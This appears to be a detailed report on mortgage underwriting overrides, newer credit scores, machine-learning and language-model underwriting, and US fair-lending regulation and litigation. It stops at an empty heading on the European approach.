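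An earlier version of this research, Giacoletti and Heimer's *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* (2021), drew a stronger conclusion, attributing at least half of the unexplained gap to loan officers' subjectivity. The 2026 version emphasises incentives and delays instead. Its first-week gap of 2.4 points is close to the two points Bhutta and colleagues found, now that both studies control for credit scores and AUS results, and the two studies disagree mainly about the cause.

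### The race of the loan officer

Loan officers seem to matter more than their lack of formal authority suggests. In the data that Giacoletti and colleagues used, knowing which officer handled an application improved predictions of the outcome about twice as much as knowing which lender received it. Part of that improvement arises simply because there are far more officers than lenders.

Frame and colleagues matched applications to loan officers and found that minority applicants were less likely than others to complete an application, to have a completed application approved, and to take up the loan. All three gaps were smaller when the officer also belonged to a minority. However, minority officers handled only 15 percent of loans, while minorities made up 39 percent of the population, according to slides by Vickery (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference.

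Minority borrowers who worked with minority officers also defaulted less. If those officers were simply more lenient, their borrowers should have defaulted more. The officers may communicate better with these applicants, understand unfamiliar kinds of income, or put more work into the file. Or the applicants who find a minority officer may differ from those who don't.

Whatever the reason, much of this effect must come before the underwriter's decision. An applicant who never completes the paperwork doesn't appear in override figures, and a better-prepared file can change the automated result from Refer to Accept without an override.

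### When the credit record is a poor guide

Overrides could also make lending fairer by correcting the model's mistakes. A model is most likely to misjudge people with *thin files*, credit reports with too few accounts to show much about how someone handles debt. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on this problem, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?*, which concerns credit data that are noisier, and so less informative, for minority borrowers.

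A noisy score can exclude good borrowers even if it is right on average. Suppose that in each of two groups of applicants, half have a 2 percent chance of default and half have a 14 percent chance. The first group has long credit records, so the model can separate the two halves. The second has thin files, so the model gives everyone the average, 8 percent. A lender that breaks even at a 7.7 percent chance of default, as in the earlier example, will approve the safer half of the first group and nobody from the second.

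The lender has applied the same standard to both groups, and its forecast for the second is accurate on average. But it has turned away every safe borrower in that group. Approving the whole group would lose money, so the lender needs information that separates the safe half from the risky half, such as a record of rent payments. Noise can also lead to too many approvals. If the group's average risk were 6 percent, the lender would approve everyone in it, including people who were likely to struggle.

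An underwriter could collect that information and use it to approve someone the model had referred. But if the information is easy to record, adding it to the model, as Fannie Mae did with rent payments, would also help applicants whose underwriters would not have thought to ask for it. Human review has a clearer advantage with unusual evidence, such as Kovac's hospital records, and with errors in the credit report. In the survey data that Giacoletti and colleagues used, Black borrowers were more likely than otherwise similar borrowers to have had to resolve credit errors before getting their mortgage.

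### A second look at denials

In a second-review programme, another person re-examines an application before the lender sends out a denial. This gives every applicant a person looking for a way to approve them, which well-connected applicants may already have. Reviewers could start with the many applications that lenders denied after an AUS Accept. By the estimates in the first table, the AUS had accepted about half of the Black applicants whom lenders denied, or roughly 64,000 people in two years. Many of those denials may rest on a missing document or a failed check, which a reviewer could try to fix without disputing anyone's assessment of credit risk.

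Some evidence suggests that further work on a file can correct mistakes. The month-end results and the results for minority loan officers both show more approvals for minority applicants and fewer defaults, which is what successful corrections would produce. In their field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu also found fewer wrongful rejections when people corrected an algorithm. None of these studies tested a second review of denied mortgages, and in the two mortgage studies, loan officers did the work, not underwriters.

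In ordinary overrides, however, White applicants benefit more often than similar minority applicants when an underwriter takes a second look at an application the AUS did not accept. A reviewer with the same habits as the first underwriter could widen the gap. Removing human review does not reliably narrow it either, since lending to Black borrowers barely grew when the FHA stopped requiring such review in 2016.

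A lender can test its second reviews because each reversed denial produces a repayment record. It can send a random half of its denials to a reviewer and compare how many the reviewer reverses in each racial group. It can then check whether those borrowers default more often than borrowers who narrowly passed the first time.

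## What changes when classic FICO gives way to newer scores and machine learning?

Replacing classic FICO with a newer credit score changes what some borrowers pay for a mortgage and can lift them over a lender's minimum score. It does not change the recommendation from Desktop Underwriter (DU), because Fannie Mae's software does not use credit scores to judge risk. The new scores are one of three developments that people often run together:

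| Change | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A new credit score | A lender uses VantageScore 4.0 instead of classic FICO | The price of the loan, and whether the applicant clears a minimum score |
| A new AUS model | DU starts to count a year of bank records | The recommendation |
| AI that handles the file | Software reads pay stubs or drafts a decision | The facts that go into the AUS, or the underwriter's own work |

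### What the newer scores measure

Credit score developers take a large sample of old credit files and find out who later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt, usually within two years (Albanesi and Vamossy, *Credit Scores*, 2024). They then weight the facts in the files so that the score separates those people from the rest as well as possible. DU's risk model has a narrower target. Fannie Mae fits it to the mortgages it has bought and considers it a better predictor of their performance than a credit score (*There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores*, 2026).

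Classic FICO works mostly from a snapshot of the credit file. Suppose two people each owe $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. One has paid the balance down from $9,000 over the past year, while the other has run it up from $500. A snapshot shows the same balance for both. VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T use *trended data*, a record of balances and payments over time, so they can rate the person who is paying off debt as safer.

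| | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | FICO 10T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances over time | No | Yes | Yes, for the previous 24 months |
| Rent payments, if the bureaus have them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit history needed for a score | Six months | One month | Six months |
| Status at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Accepted | Accepted | Planned for 2028 |

The 24-month figure comes from ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA nearing deal to use new FICO credit scoring model for mortgages* (2025). Fair Isaac fits a separate version of its score to each bureau's data. VantageScore, which the three bureaus own jointly, applies one formula to all their files.

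The shorter history requirement helps VantageScore 4.0 cover more people. *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reports that it can score about 33 million more adults than either FICO model, of whom nearly 5 million are ready for a mortgage. The newly covered adults include an estimated 24 million with dormant files, 77 percent of whom rank as near prime or better. But that ranking comes from the score itself, so it can't confirm that these people are good risks. Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive with 44 years in the business, warned in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) that lenders would be deciding on less credit data. Scores based on a month of history are probably noisier than average because any formula has little data to work with.

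### How far the switch has gone

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved both newer scores in 2022 and planned to require lenders to supply both on every loan. In 2025 it decided instead to let lenders choose between classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. A trial with up to 50 lenders began in May 2026.

FHFA director Bill Pulte ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 4 September 2026 to accept VantageScore 4.0 from every approved lender. They formally made the change on 9 September, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026). Since 1 October, they have also charged the same upfront fees for a given number on either score.

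Estimates of how much lenders use VantageScore 4.0 vary widely. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of the conventional applications lenders created in DU in September included the score. *FICO loses ‘meaningful’ market share to VantageScore in the third quarter* (Kingsley, 2026) reports that the score accounted for only about 6 percent of each company's new business that quarter. *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives VantageScore's own count, which rose from 5 percent of newly securitized mortgages in September to more than 20 percent in October.

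These figures can all be right. A September application may not become a finished loan until October or November, and a loan whose application includes a VantageScore may still be priced using FICO. Pennymac, for example, requires both scores when it buys such loans from other lenders.

FICO 10T is further off. On 24 November the FHFA published a timetable that aims for full adoption in September 2028. Classic FICO is also tentatively due to retire that year, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). The FHA announced in April 2026 that it would permit both newer scores, and it was moving towards adopting FICO 10T in 2027, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026).

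### What Desktop Underwriter does with a credit score

When Fannie Mae introduced DU in 1995, credit scores were DU's main measure of creditworthiness. In 2000 Fannie Mae replaced them with its own analysis of the credit report. For DU to find a loan eligible, a single borrower still needed a score of at least 620, and two or more borrowers needed an average of at least 620.

Fannie Mae removed that minimum credit score for new applications from 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) explains that DU now applies a minimum standard based on its own assessment of the borrower's credit record. The same update dropped a minimum score of 720 for borrowers who were financing a second home or investment property and already had many financed properties.

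Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a "negligible" effect on how many applications receive an Approve/Eligible result. If that forecast was right, either DU's own standard stops most of the applicants that the 620 rule used to stop, or few such people apply for these loans. Applicants may not notice the change if their lender has kept 620 as an overlay.

The score still affects the loan's price, the information investors receive, and eligibility for manual underwriting. DU had much of the new scores' information before they arrived. Fannie Mae rebuilt the model with trended data from 3.7 million credit reports, according to its 2016 paper *Trended Credit Data Improves DU Risk Assessment*. It later added rent payments.

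Fair Isaac says that lenders could approve 5 percent more mortgages without added risk by using FICO 10T instead of the current score. A lender that decides by the score could see that gain, but it would not carry over to DU's recommendations, which ignore the score and already use similar data.

Freddie Mac's system, LPA, may work differently. Freddie Mac's older guide *Credit Scores* explains that LPA selects one "Underwriting Score" for each borrower, which measures the risk in that person's credit record. If LPA still relies on this number, a new score could change some recommendations. The same is true of the FHA's TOTAL, which has traditionally used a credit score.

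### When two scores disagree

Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, said the company had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing the loan, so 708 would have counted as 688. Now it counts as 708. The borrower's income, debts and credit record are the same under either score, but the fee can be lower.

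A gap that large can also make an override unnecessary. Paul Kovac's FICO score is 612, and his lender's overlay requires 640. To approve him, someone would have to waive the rule and explain why. Suppose his VantageScore is also 66 points higher, at 678. If the lender accepts either score, it can order the VantageScore, and Kovac meets the minimum. A later audit of exceptions would not find his loan because nobody made an exception.

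The choice of score can also determine whether an underwriter may decide a case herself. If DU returns a Refer with Caution on an ordinary fixed-rate loan, she cannot manually approve Kovac using his FICO score, because it is below Fannie Mae's minimum of 620. In September 2026 Fannie Mae still required classic FICO for manual underwriting, but it now also accepts VantageScore 4.0. Kovac's VantageScore of 678 would meet the minimum, and she could then consider his hospital records. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications*, its revised requirements for these loans take effect on 22 February 2027 and include a common minimum for fixed-rate and adjustable-rate loans.

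The 642 and 708 scores come from a lender's anecdote, and a lender that promotes the new score has no reason to mention borrowers who do worse on it. Rocket Mortgage reported average savings of $1,600 at closing, but that average includes only borrowers who saved money with VantageScore.

Letting lenders choose a score for each loan can make borrowers look safer than they are, even if both scores are equally accurate. Suppose a borrower's record merits 680, and each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. Either score alone averages 680. The higher of the two is 700 three times in four and 660 the rest of the time, for an average of 690. A lender that always picks the higher score therefore gains ten points on average, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac collects too small a fee for the risk.

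Nobody has published a measurement of how often lenders pick the higher of the two scores. Many may use one score for all their loans because ordering both costs more. The FHFA requires lenders to use the same scoring model for every borrower on a loan and says it will introduce further safeguards as appropriate. Its original plan to collect both scores on every loan would have made it harder for lenders to benefit from picking the higher one.

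### Testing new scores on old loans

The FHFA says the newer scores predict default better than classic FICO. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published FICO 10T scores for loans they acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, along with more VantageScore data. Outsiders can now use this data to compare both newer scores with classic FICO on the same mortgages.

Such a comparison can flatter a new score, because lenders used the old one to help choose the loans. Suppose an old and a new score are equally good, and each rates half of 400 applicants high and half low:

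| Old score | New score | Applicants | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 2 |
| High | Low | 100 | 6 |
| Low | High | 100 | 6 |
| Low | Low | 100 | 12 |

Lenders approve only the 200 applicants with a high old score. Among those borrowers, the new score separates a group with a 2 percent default rate from one with a 6 percent rate. The old score can't distinguish the two groups because it is high for everyone. A researcher who had only the approved loans would conclude that the new score was far better.

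The real data are less extreme, since lenders approved people with a wide range of FICO scores and considered many other factors, but the bias still favours the new scores by an unknown amount. If lenders turned away most people without a classic FICO score, the data also can't show how those people would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again, because lenders chose borrowers partly by their classic FICO scores.

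Investors can also compare some of the internal risk metrics that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released. Bank of America recommends adding these metrics to delinquency models but says other measures will still be needed (Sinnock, 2026, *BofA*).

### What machine learning adds to a default model

A *logit*, the standard older method, gives each fact about a borrower a weight and adds the weights up. A high DTI counts equally against everyone unless the statistician specifies otherwise. A *random forest*, a common machine-learning method, builds hundreds of decision trees that sort borrowers into smaller and smaller groups, and averages the trees' predictions. It can find that a high DTI matters much more for borrowers with small down payments than for others, without the statistician having to specify this.

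In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a logit with a random forest on millions of US mortgages, giving both the same information. They paired borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who did not and measured how often each model rated the defaulter as riskier. The logit was right for about 85 percent of pairs and the random forest for about 86 percent. Mortgage data were apparently informative enough that a better method added little.

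Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch. In a simulated competitive lending market, the random forest also widened the differences in interest rates between racial groups and within them.

Fuster and colleagues found that most of the effect came from the random forest's greater flexibility in relating the permitted facts to default, rather than from its inferring borrowers' race from other facts. Suppose a logit predicts a 5 percent chance of default for everyone in two groups of 100. A more flexible model predicts 3 percent for 75 people in the first group and 11 percent for the other 25. In the second group, it predicts 2 percent for 40 people and 7 percent for the other 60. Both groups still average 5 percent, but predicted risk falls for three-quarters of the first group and only two-fifths of the second.

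Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used Experian credit records for a million households from 2004 to 2015 to build a model that combined a deep neural network with gradient boosting. They trained the model on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later. It ranked about 91 percent of pairs correctly, compared with about 85 percent for a widely used credit score.

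The score also placed 41 percent of people in a risk category that did not match their actual chance of default. The error rate was 70 percent among near-prime borrowers, whose records are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and 26 percent among those with the best scores. If the same pattern holds for mortgage applicants, the score is least reliable near the cutoffs where lenders make exceptions.

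Young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers ranked higher under the new model. The likely reason is that it gave less weight to features common among people new to credit:

| Factor | Share of variation in the credit score | Share of variation in the machine-learning ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts owed | 30% | 49% |
| Length of credit history | 15% | 8% |
| New credit | 10% | 5% |
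| Mix of credit types | 10% | 5% |

The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Fuster and colleagues changed only the statistical method. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score whose developers chose their own inputs and weights, so some of the improvement could come from better inputs or weights. The two researchers also note that score developers may accept restrictions for transparency, such as ensuring that a missed payment never raises a score.

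The six-point gain probably overstates what a mortgage lender could expect. It concerns default on any debt, and 18 percent of the sample defaulted by that definition. Of the people in default in one quarter, 85 percent were still in default in the next. Some of a model's accuracy therefore comes from recognising people already in serious trouble, few of whom would be applying for a mortgage. The test also used an older commercial score, and DU had stopped relying on scores before the data begin.

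Machine learning may not be new to automated underwriting either. Researchers have described the version of TOTAL that the FHA installed in 2012 as machine learning, though the FHA does not publish the formula. If they are right, lenders were already relying on a machine learning model in 2016, when the FHA dropped its human-review rule and delinquency did not detectably rise.

### Language models as underwriters

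A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could read a whole application and write a recommendation with reasons. Fannie Mae fits its AUS, DU, to the repayment records of its own loans, but a general-purpose language model learns mainly from text and has no comparable record of which borrowers repaid.

Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They gave language models from several companies real loan applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, especially at low credit scores. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a White applicant for the same chance of approval.

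Telling the model to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging, but it also shows how much a recommendation can depend on one sentence in the instructions. Two employees who phrased the request differently could get different answers on the same file, which can't happen with DU because its formula is fixed.

The experiment is good evidence about unequal treatment by those models, because it varied only race and the credit score. It is weaker evidence about lending, because a lender would not normally tell the model an applicant's race, though a name or address might suggest it. The models are also well out of date, and current ones could do better or worse.

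The language models' recommendations matched lenders' real decisions fairly well, but this does not show that the models can judge risk. The underwriters in Freddie Mac's test also made conventional decisions, and they predicted delinquency no better than chance. In a convincing test, a language model, an AUS and a group of underwriters would evaluate the same loans, with known outcomes that occurred after the model's training data ended.

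Automation has gone further in the work around the decision. Freddie Mac's asset and income modeler automatically assesses an applicant's assets, income and employment using data from outside providers, according to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*. Fannie Mae announced in 2025 that it would use software from the data company Palantir to look for mortgage fraud. Both tools take over checks that people have traditionally done, but neither decides whether a borrower is a good risk.

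### What is left for the underwriter

An underwriter can improve on a recommendation by using information the model lacks, but newer AUS models have more of that information. DU once considered bank-account records only for applicants without a credit score. Since 2025, it has also been able to consider them for some applicants with a score, if the lender supplies a 12-month report from an approved provider (Fannie Mae, 2025). When the lender also uses that report to document the borrower's savings, it needs to review only the most recent 30 or 60 days, depending on the transaction, so the model may use ten months of transactions that no person has read.

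This makes it easier to count the same fact twice. Suppose Kovac's underwriter notices that his card balances have been rising and denies him after an Accept. DU would already have counted those balances, so her denial weighs them again without adding information. She may not know DU counted them, because the lender receives a recommendation and some messages but not the formula. More flexible models are likely to make this worse. Under an old knock-out rule she could see that a DTI was too high, but in a random forest the effect of DTI depends on many other facts. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, people corrected an algorithm more successfully when they could see the main factors behind its recommendation, so a model that is harder to explain may also be harder to correct.

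She can still check facts and supply causes that bank records don't show, such as Kovac's time in hospital. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.2-03, Accuracy of Credit Information in a Credit Report* (2017) makes the lender responsible for determining that the data DU evaluated were accurate, and that task is no less important with a better model. Using more data can also introduce more errors, such as somebody else's account in a credit report.

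Underwriters will probably spend more time on conflicting records, suspected fraud and unusual incomes, and less on ordinary salaried applicants. This is an inference from how the tools work, since none of these studies measured how underwriters spend their time. Software could eventually take over some of the verification work too, because data that come straight from a bank or payroll company are harder for a borrower to forge than a paper statement, and software can compare them with the application in seconds.

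The files that still reach an underwriter will probably be harder. Suppose an AUS refers 100 applicants. Half have paid their rent on time for a year and have a 4 percent chance of default, and the other half have a 16 percent chance. An underwriter who asks about rent can approve the safer 50 and expect two defaults. If the AUS starts to count rent, it accepts those 50 itself and refers only the other half to her. She might find ten among them with a 7 percent chance of default, which is still below the 7.7 percent at which the lender in the earlier example breaks even. Her approvals have fallen from 50 to ten and their default rate has nearly doubled, though her judgement is as good as before.

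## What do regulators and loan buyers require of the person in the process?

US regulators have never set a limit on how often a person may overrule a credit model. They have mostly expected lenders to record and justify overrides and to check that the overrides do not favour one racial group. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators withdrew the guidance that explained how to measure overrides. Lenders must still give denied applicants the real reasons, and they still may not legally treat applicants differently because of race.

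### Counting overrides

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave the fullest instructions in a 1997 bulletin. Its examiners had found banks using scoring models inconsistently, with too many overrides. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) divides overrides into three types:

| Type | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A special rule for certain kinds of application | A lender's overlay on scores |
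| Informational | Facts the model lacks | The applicant keeps large deposits at the bank |
| Intuitive | "Gut feeling" | An underwriter distrusts an applicant's new job |

The bulletin also defines two rates:

high-side override rate = applicants above the cutoff whom the bank declines ÷ all applicants above the cutoff

low-side override rate = applicants below the cutoff whom the bank approves ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

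If an Accept counts as a score above the cutoff, mortgage lenders in 2018 and 2019 had a high-side rate of 6.9 percent and a low-side rate of 39.6 percent. Both figures include decisions that involved no personal judgement, such as denials after a low appraisal. The OCC therefore also wanted banks to track overrides by reason.

Some banks made their override rates look lower by defining a grey band around the cutoff, say from 190 to 210, and excluding everyone in it from the count. Suppose 200 applicants score below 190 and the bank approves ten of them, while another 200 fall in the band and it approves 120. Excluding the band, the low-side override rate is 5 percent (10 of 200). The OCC told banks to measure from the top of the band, which gives 32.5 percent (130 of 400). The second figure is more useful because people have the most influence over decisions about applicants in the band.

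The OCC left each bank to set its own maximum override rate. It accepted that a reasonable rate depends on the product and on whether the model advises staff or makes the decision. It also accepted that overrides may rise for a while when a bank adopts a new system, but warned that too many would defeat the purpose of having a model. Perspectives, a Federal Reserve publication, treats frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies or objectives.

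The reasons staff give for overrides and the borrowers' repayment records can help show whether the model or the staff are at fault for a high override rate. If staff often cite a good rent record for low-side overrides and those borrowers repay, the model should probably consider rent history. If the reasons are vague and the loans go bad, the staff are probably making poor exceptions.

The OCC expected banks to phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective. Repayment records can show whether low-side overrides were effective, but not whether high-side ones were. A bank could therefore have followed the bulletin closely and still not known whether its underwriters were turning away good borrowers.

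### Comparing how applicants are treated

In their *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, the OCC and four other federal agencies treat overrides as a possible sign of discrimination. The warning signs they list include unclear guidance on overrides, poor records of the reasons for them, a relatively high override rate and loan officers whose pay depends on volume. The agencies also tell examiners that unequal treatment is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because lenders have more discretion over them and can choose whom to help.

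The 2009 appendix to the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* describes how to compare individual files. Suppose a bank's cutoff is 640, and it approves a White applicant who scored 605 because he has been in the same job for 15 years. The examiner looks for minority applicants who scored 605 or more and had been in their jobs just as long, but were denied. In a high-side override, the bank might deny a Black applicant who scored 670 because she had just changed jobs. The examiner then looks for White applicants who scored 670 or less and had also just changed jobs, but were approved. The bank has to explain any difference in treatment.

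Asurity advises lenders to test high-side and low-side overrides separately. Suppose a lender overrides the model for five in every 100 White applicants and five in every 100 Black applicants. The override rates are equal, but four of the five White overrides could be approvals while four of the five Black overrides could be denials.

File comparisons can miss help that an applicant received before anyone ran the model. The OCC recognised this in a 1997 bulletin and told banks to give all applicants similar assistance and to control how staff describe credit information before entering it.

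### The 2026 guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the 1997 bulletin, including its definitions of override rates.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says banks should test a model before using it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, watch for deterioration and have independent experts challenge it. The sections on using, validating and monitoring models do not discuss people overruling a model on individual applications. The closest passage says that if a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its output with actual outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement.

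The guidance is also limited in scope and force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes simple rule-based software, which includes most overlays. It also excludes generative AI, such as a language model that drafts credit decisions, though the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. These agencies do not supervise the many mortgage lenders that are not banks.

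A bank may well keep tracking overrides because it needs the records to defend itself against a discrimination claim. But no current federal guidance on models covers how to calculate the override rate or what to do when it is high.

### Giving the real reasons for a denial

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a denial within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points.

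This duty makes intuitive overrides hard to justify. Suppose TOTAL accepts Paul Kovac's application, but his underwriter denies it because she doubts that his new job will last. If that doubt decided the matter, the notice has to give his short time in the job as the reason. She can't cite his credit history just because it sounds more respectable, and if she has only a bad feeling about the file, she has no proper reason to give. The 2009 examination appendix suggests that lenders check, when they audit themselves, whether the stated reasons match the facts the decision-maker relied on at the time.

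The reasons for a Refer can also be reasons for a denial that follows it. Suppose Kovac's DTI would have been acceptable with an Accept but is too high for manual underwriting, and the underwriter denies him for it. A notice that mentions only his DTI would leave out why he faced the stricter limit. In a similar case in the examination appendix, a low credit score sends an applicant to a stricter process, and the lender must also disclose why the score was low. The passage is about credit scores, but the same reasoning would apply to a Refer from an AUS.

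The reasons are fairly easy to find with a simple scorecard, which awards separate points for each fact. One method in the official commentary on Regulation B compares the applicant with people who barely passed. If Kovac scores 25 points below their average for his payment record and 5 points below for his savings, his payment record is the more important reason. A random forest has no separate points to compare, so lenders have to estimate how much each fact mattered, and two reasonable methods may give different answers.

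The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the position in a 2022 circular that the regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain. So a lender that can't work out why its model rejected applicants has a legal reason not to let that model deny them.

### What changed on disparate impact

Federal regulators used to treat disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than others, as possible evidence of discrimination under ECOA. They stopped after an April 2025 executive order told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the consumer law group NCLC.

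The OCC removed disparate impact from its fair-lending handbook in July 2025, according to American Legal Blogger. The FDIC followed in August and now looks only for disparate treatment, according to Reg Report's *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’* (2025). The CFPB changed Regulation B itself, which had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. Under its new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It also deleted the paragraph in its examination procedures that listed disparate impact as a way to prove discrimination, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports.

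This does not settle the law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. State standards are also unaffected, according to Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*.

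The change leaves the main legal basis for override comparisons intact, because they test for disparate treatment. An underwriter who excuses late payments only for White applicants faces the same legal risk as before, but a lender whose savings rule turns away more Black applicants has less to fear from federal examiners. A cautious lender might respond to this incentive by cutting discretion and adding overlays, even where the overlays exclude more minority borrowers than the discretion did.

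### Overrides in court

The clearest case against overrides involved home-improvement loans at Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi. The bank scored about two-thirds of its applications, but loan officers could approve people below the cutoff or deny people above it. The Justice Department sued the bank in 1999 after a referral from the OCC.

The Justice Department's *Complaint* reports that the bank denied 32.0 percent of its 2,597 Black applicants for home-improvement loans from 1995 to 1997 and 8.9 percent of its 5,513 White applicants. These figures include both scored and unscored applications and don't adjust for differences in credit. The *Complaint* more strongly alleges that Black applicants for scored loans were at least three times as likely to be rejected as similar White applicants, after controlling for the bank's other underwriting factors. The government said that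 officers applied their criteria inconsistently, documented them poorly and worked with too little monitoring.

In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the bank denied discriminating but put $3 million into a compensation fund. The amount was based on an average of $12,000 per wrongly denied application, which implies about 250 applications. The bank's new owner had already moved decisions from branch officers to a central underwriting unit. It also capped the override rate, let only a few senior managers make policy exceptions, and had senior underwriters review every denial. The settlement barred the branches from regaining their discretion while it was in force.

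No court tested the government's statistics, and the documents don't show whether the overrides predicted repayment. As a remedy, the owner limited who could overrule the score and added a second human review of denials, so people still had a role in the decisions.

A lawsuit against Wells Fargo shows that human discretion can also protect a lender. Asian, Black and Hispanic borrowers alleged that the bank's underwriting technology had wrongly denied them loans or charged them more between 2018 and 2022. They wanted to sue as a class, which requires a question with the same answer for every member. The technology included an "enhanced credit score" and CORE, a tool that guides staff through an application, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Class certification denied in mortgage discrimination lawsuit against Wells Fargo* (2025).

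The bank replied that underwriters, not software, made the final decisions. Banking Dive reports that the borrowers accepted this but argued that the bank was exaggerating the underwriters' importance, and that a process with some discretion can still have a disparate impact. In August 2025 the judge refused to certify the class because the case lacked a common question, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification*. The borrowers had not tied hundreds of thousands of decisions together well enough to give one answer to "why was I denied", according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*, and had not linked the bank's score to the gaps in approval rates.

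The ruling did not decide whether Wells Fargo discriminated. The judge's wording echoes a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, which rejected a class action over pay and promotions that the company had left to local managers. If each denial may have its own human reason, applicants will struggle to sue as a class. The Justice Department did not need to certify a class in its case against Deposit Guaranty, which centered on the officers' discretion. So leaving the final decision to underwriters may protect a lender from borrowers' class actions while giving the government more to investigate.

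Massachusetts brought a newer kind of case against the student lender Earnest. The state Attorney General's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes allegations that the company failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-White and non-citizen applicants. The allegations also covered manual underwriting, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*.

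Earnest agreed to stop using a variable called the "Cohort Default Rate", which normally means the share of a college's former students who default on their student loans, and to drop a knockout rule based on immigration status. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) explains that Earnest also agreed to write policies for its use of AI. The variable and the knockout rule applied to everyone, so the case is less relevant to overrides than Deposit Guaranty's. However, Massachusetts pursued disparate impact when federal enforcement had been scaled back.

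### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now have rules for lenders that use their own AI. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) took effect on 6 August 2026. A lender must have written policies for its AI, name someone to be responsible for them and review them at least once a year, and hold its vendors to standards at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must disclose what AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

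Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) introduced a similar framework, effective 3 March 2026. It requires controls for bias, security and performance across the company, with documented roles and a way to escalate problems, according to JBizNews' *Mortgage lenders face strict new AI governance under GSE mandates*. These controls apply even to AI inside a vendor's document-reading or fraud-detection software. Freddie Mac also sets audit standards and requires lenders to indemnify it, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*. A lender that sells to both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must meet the stricter version of each rule.

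Fannie Mae's letter makes the lender responsible for its AI tools and lets the lender decide where people are needed, without requiring a person to review each output. This is consistent with the guarantees lenders already give both companies when they sell loans. The FHA addresses the person's role more directly by banning decisions based only on TOTAL's assessment.

### The European approach

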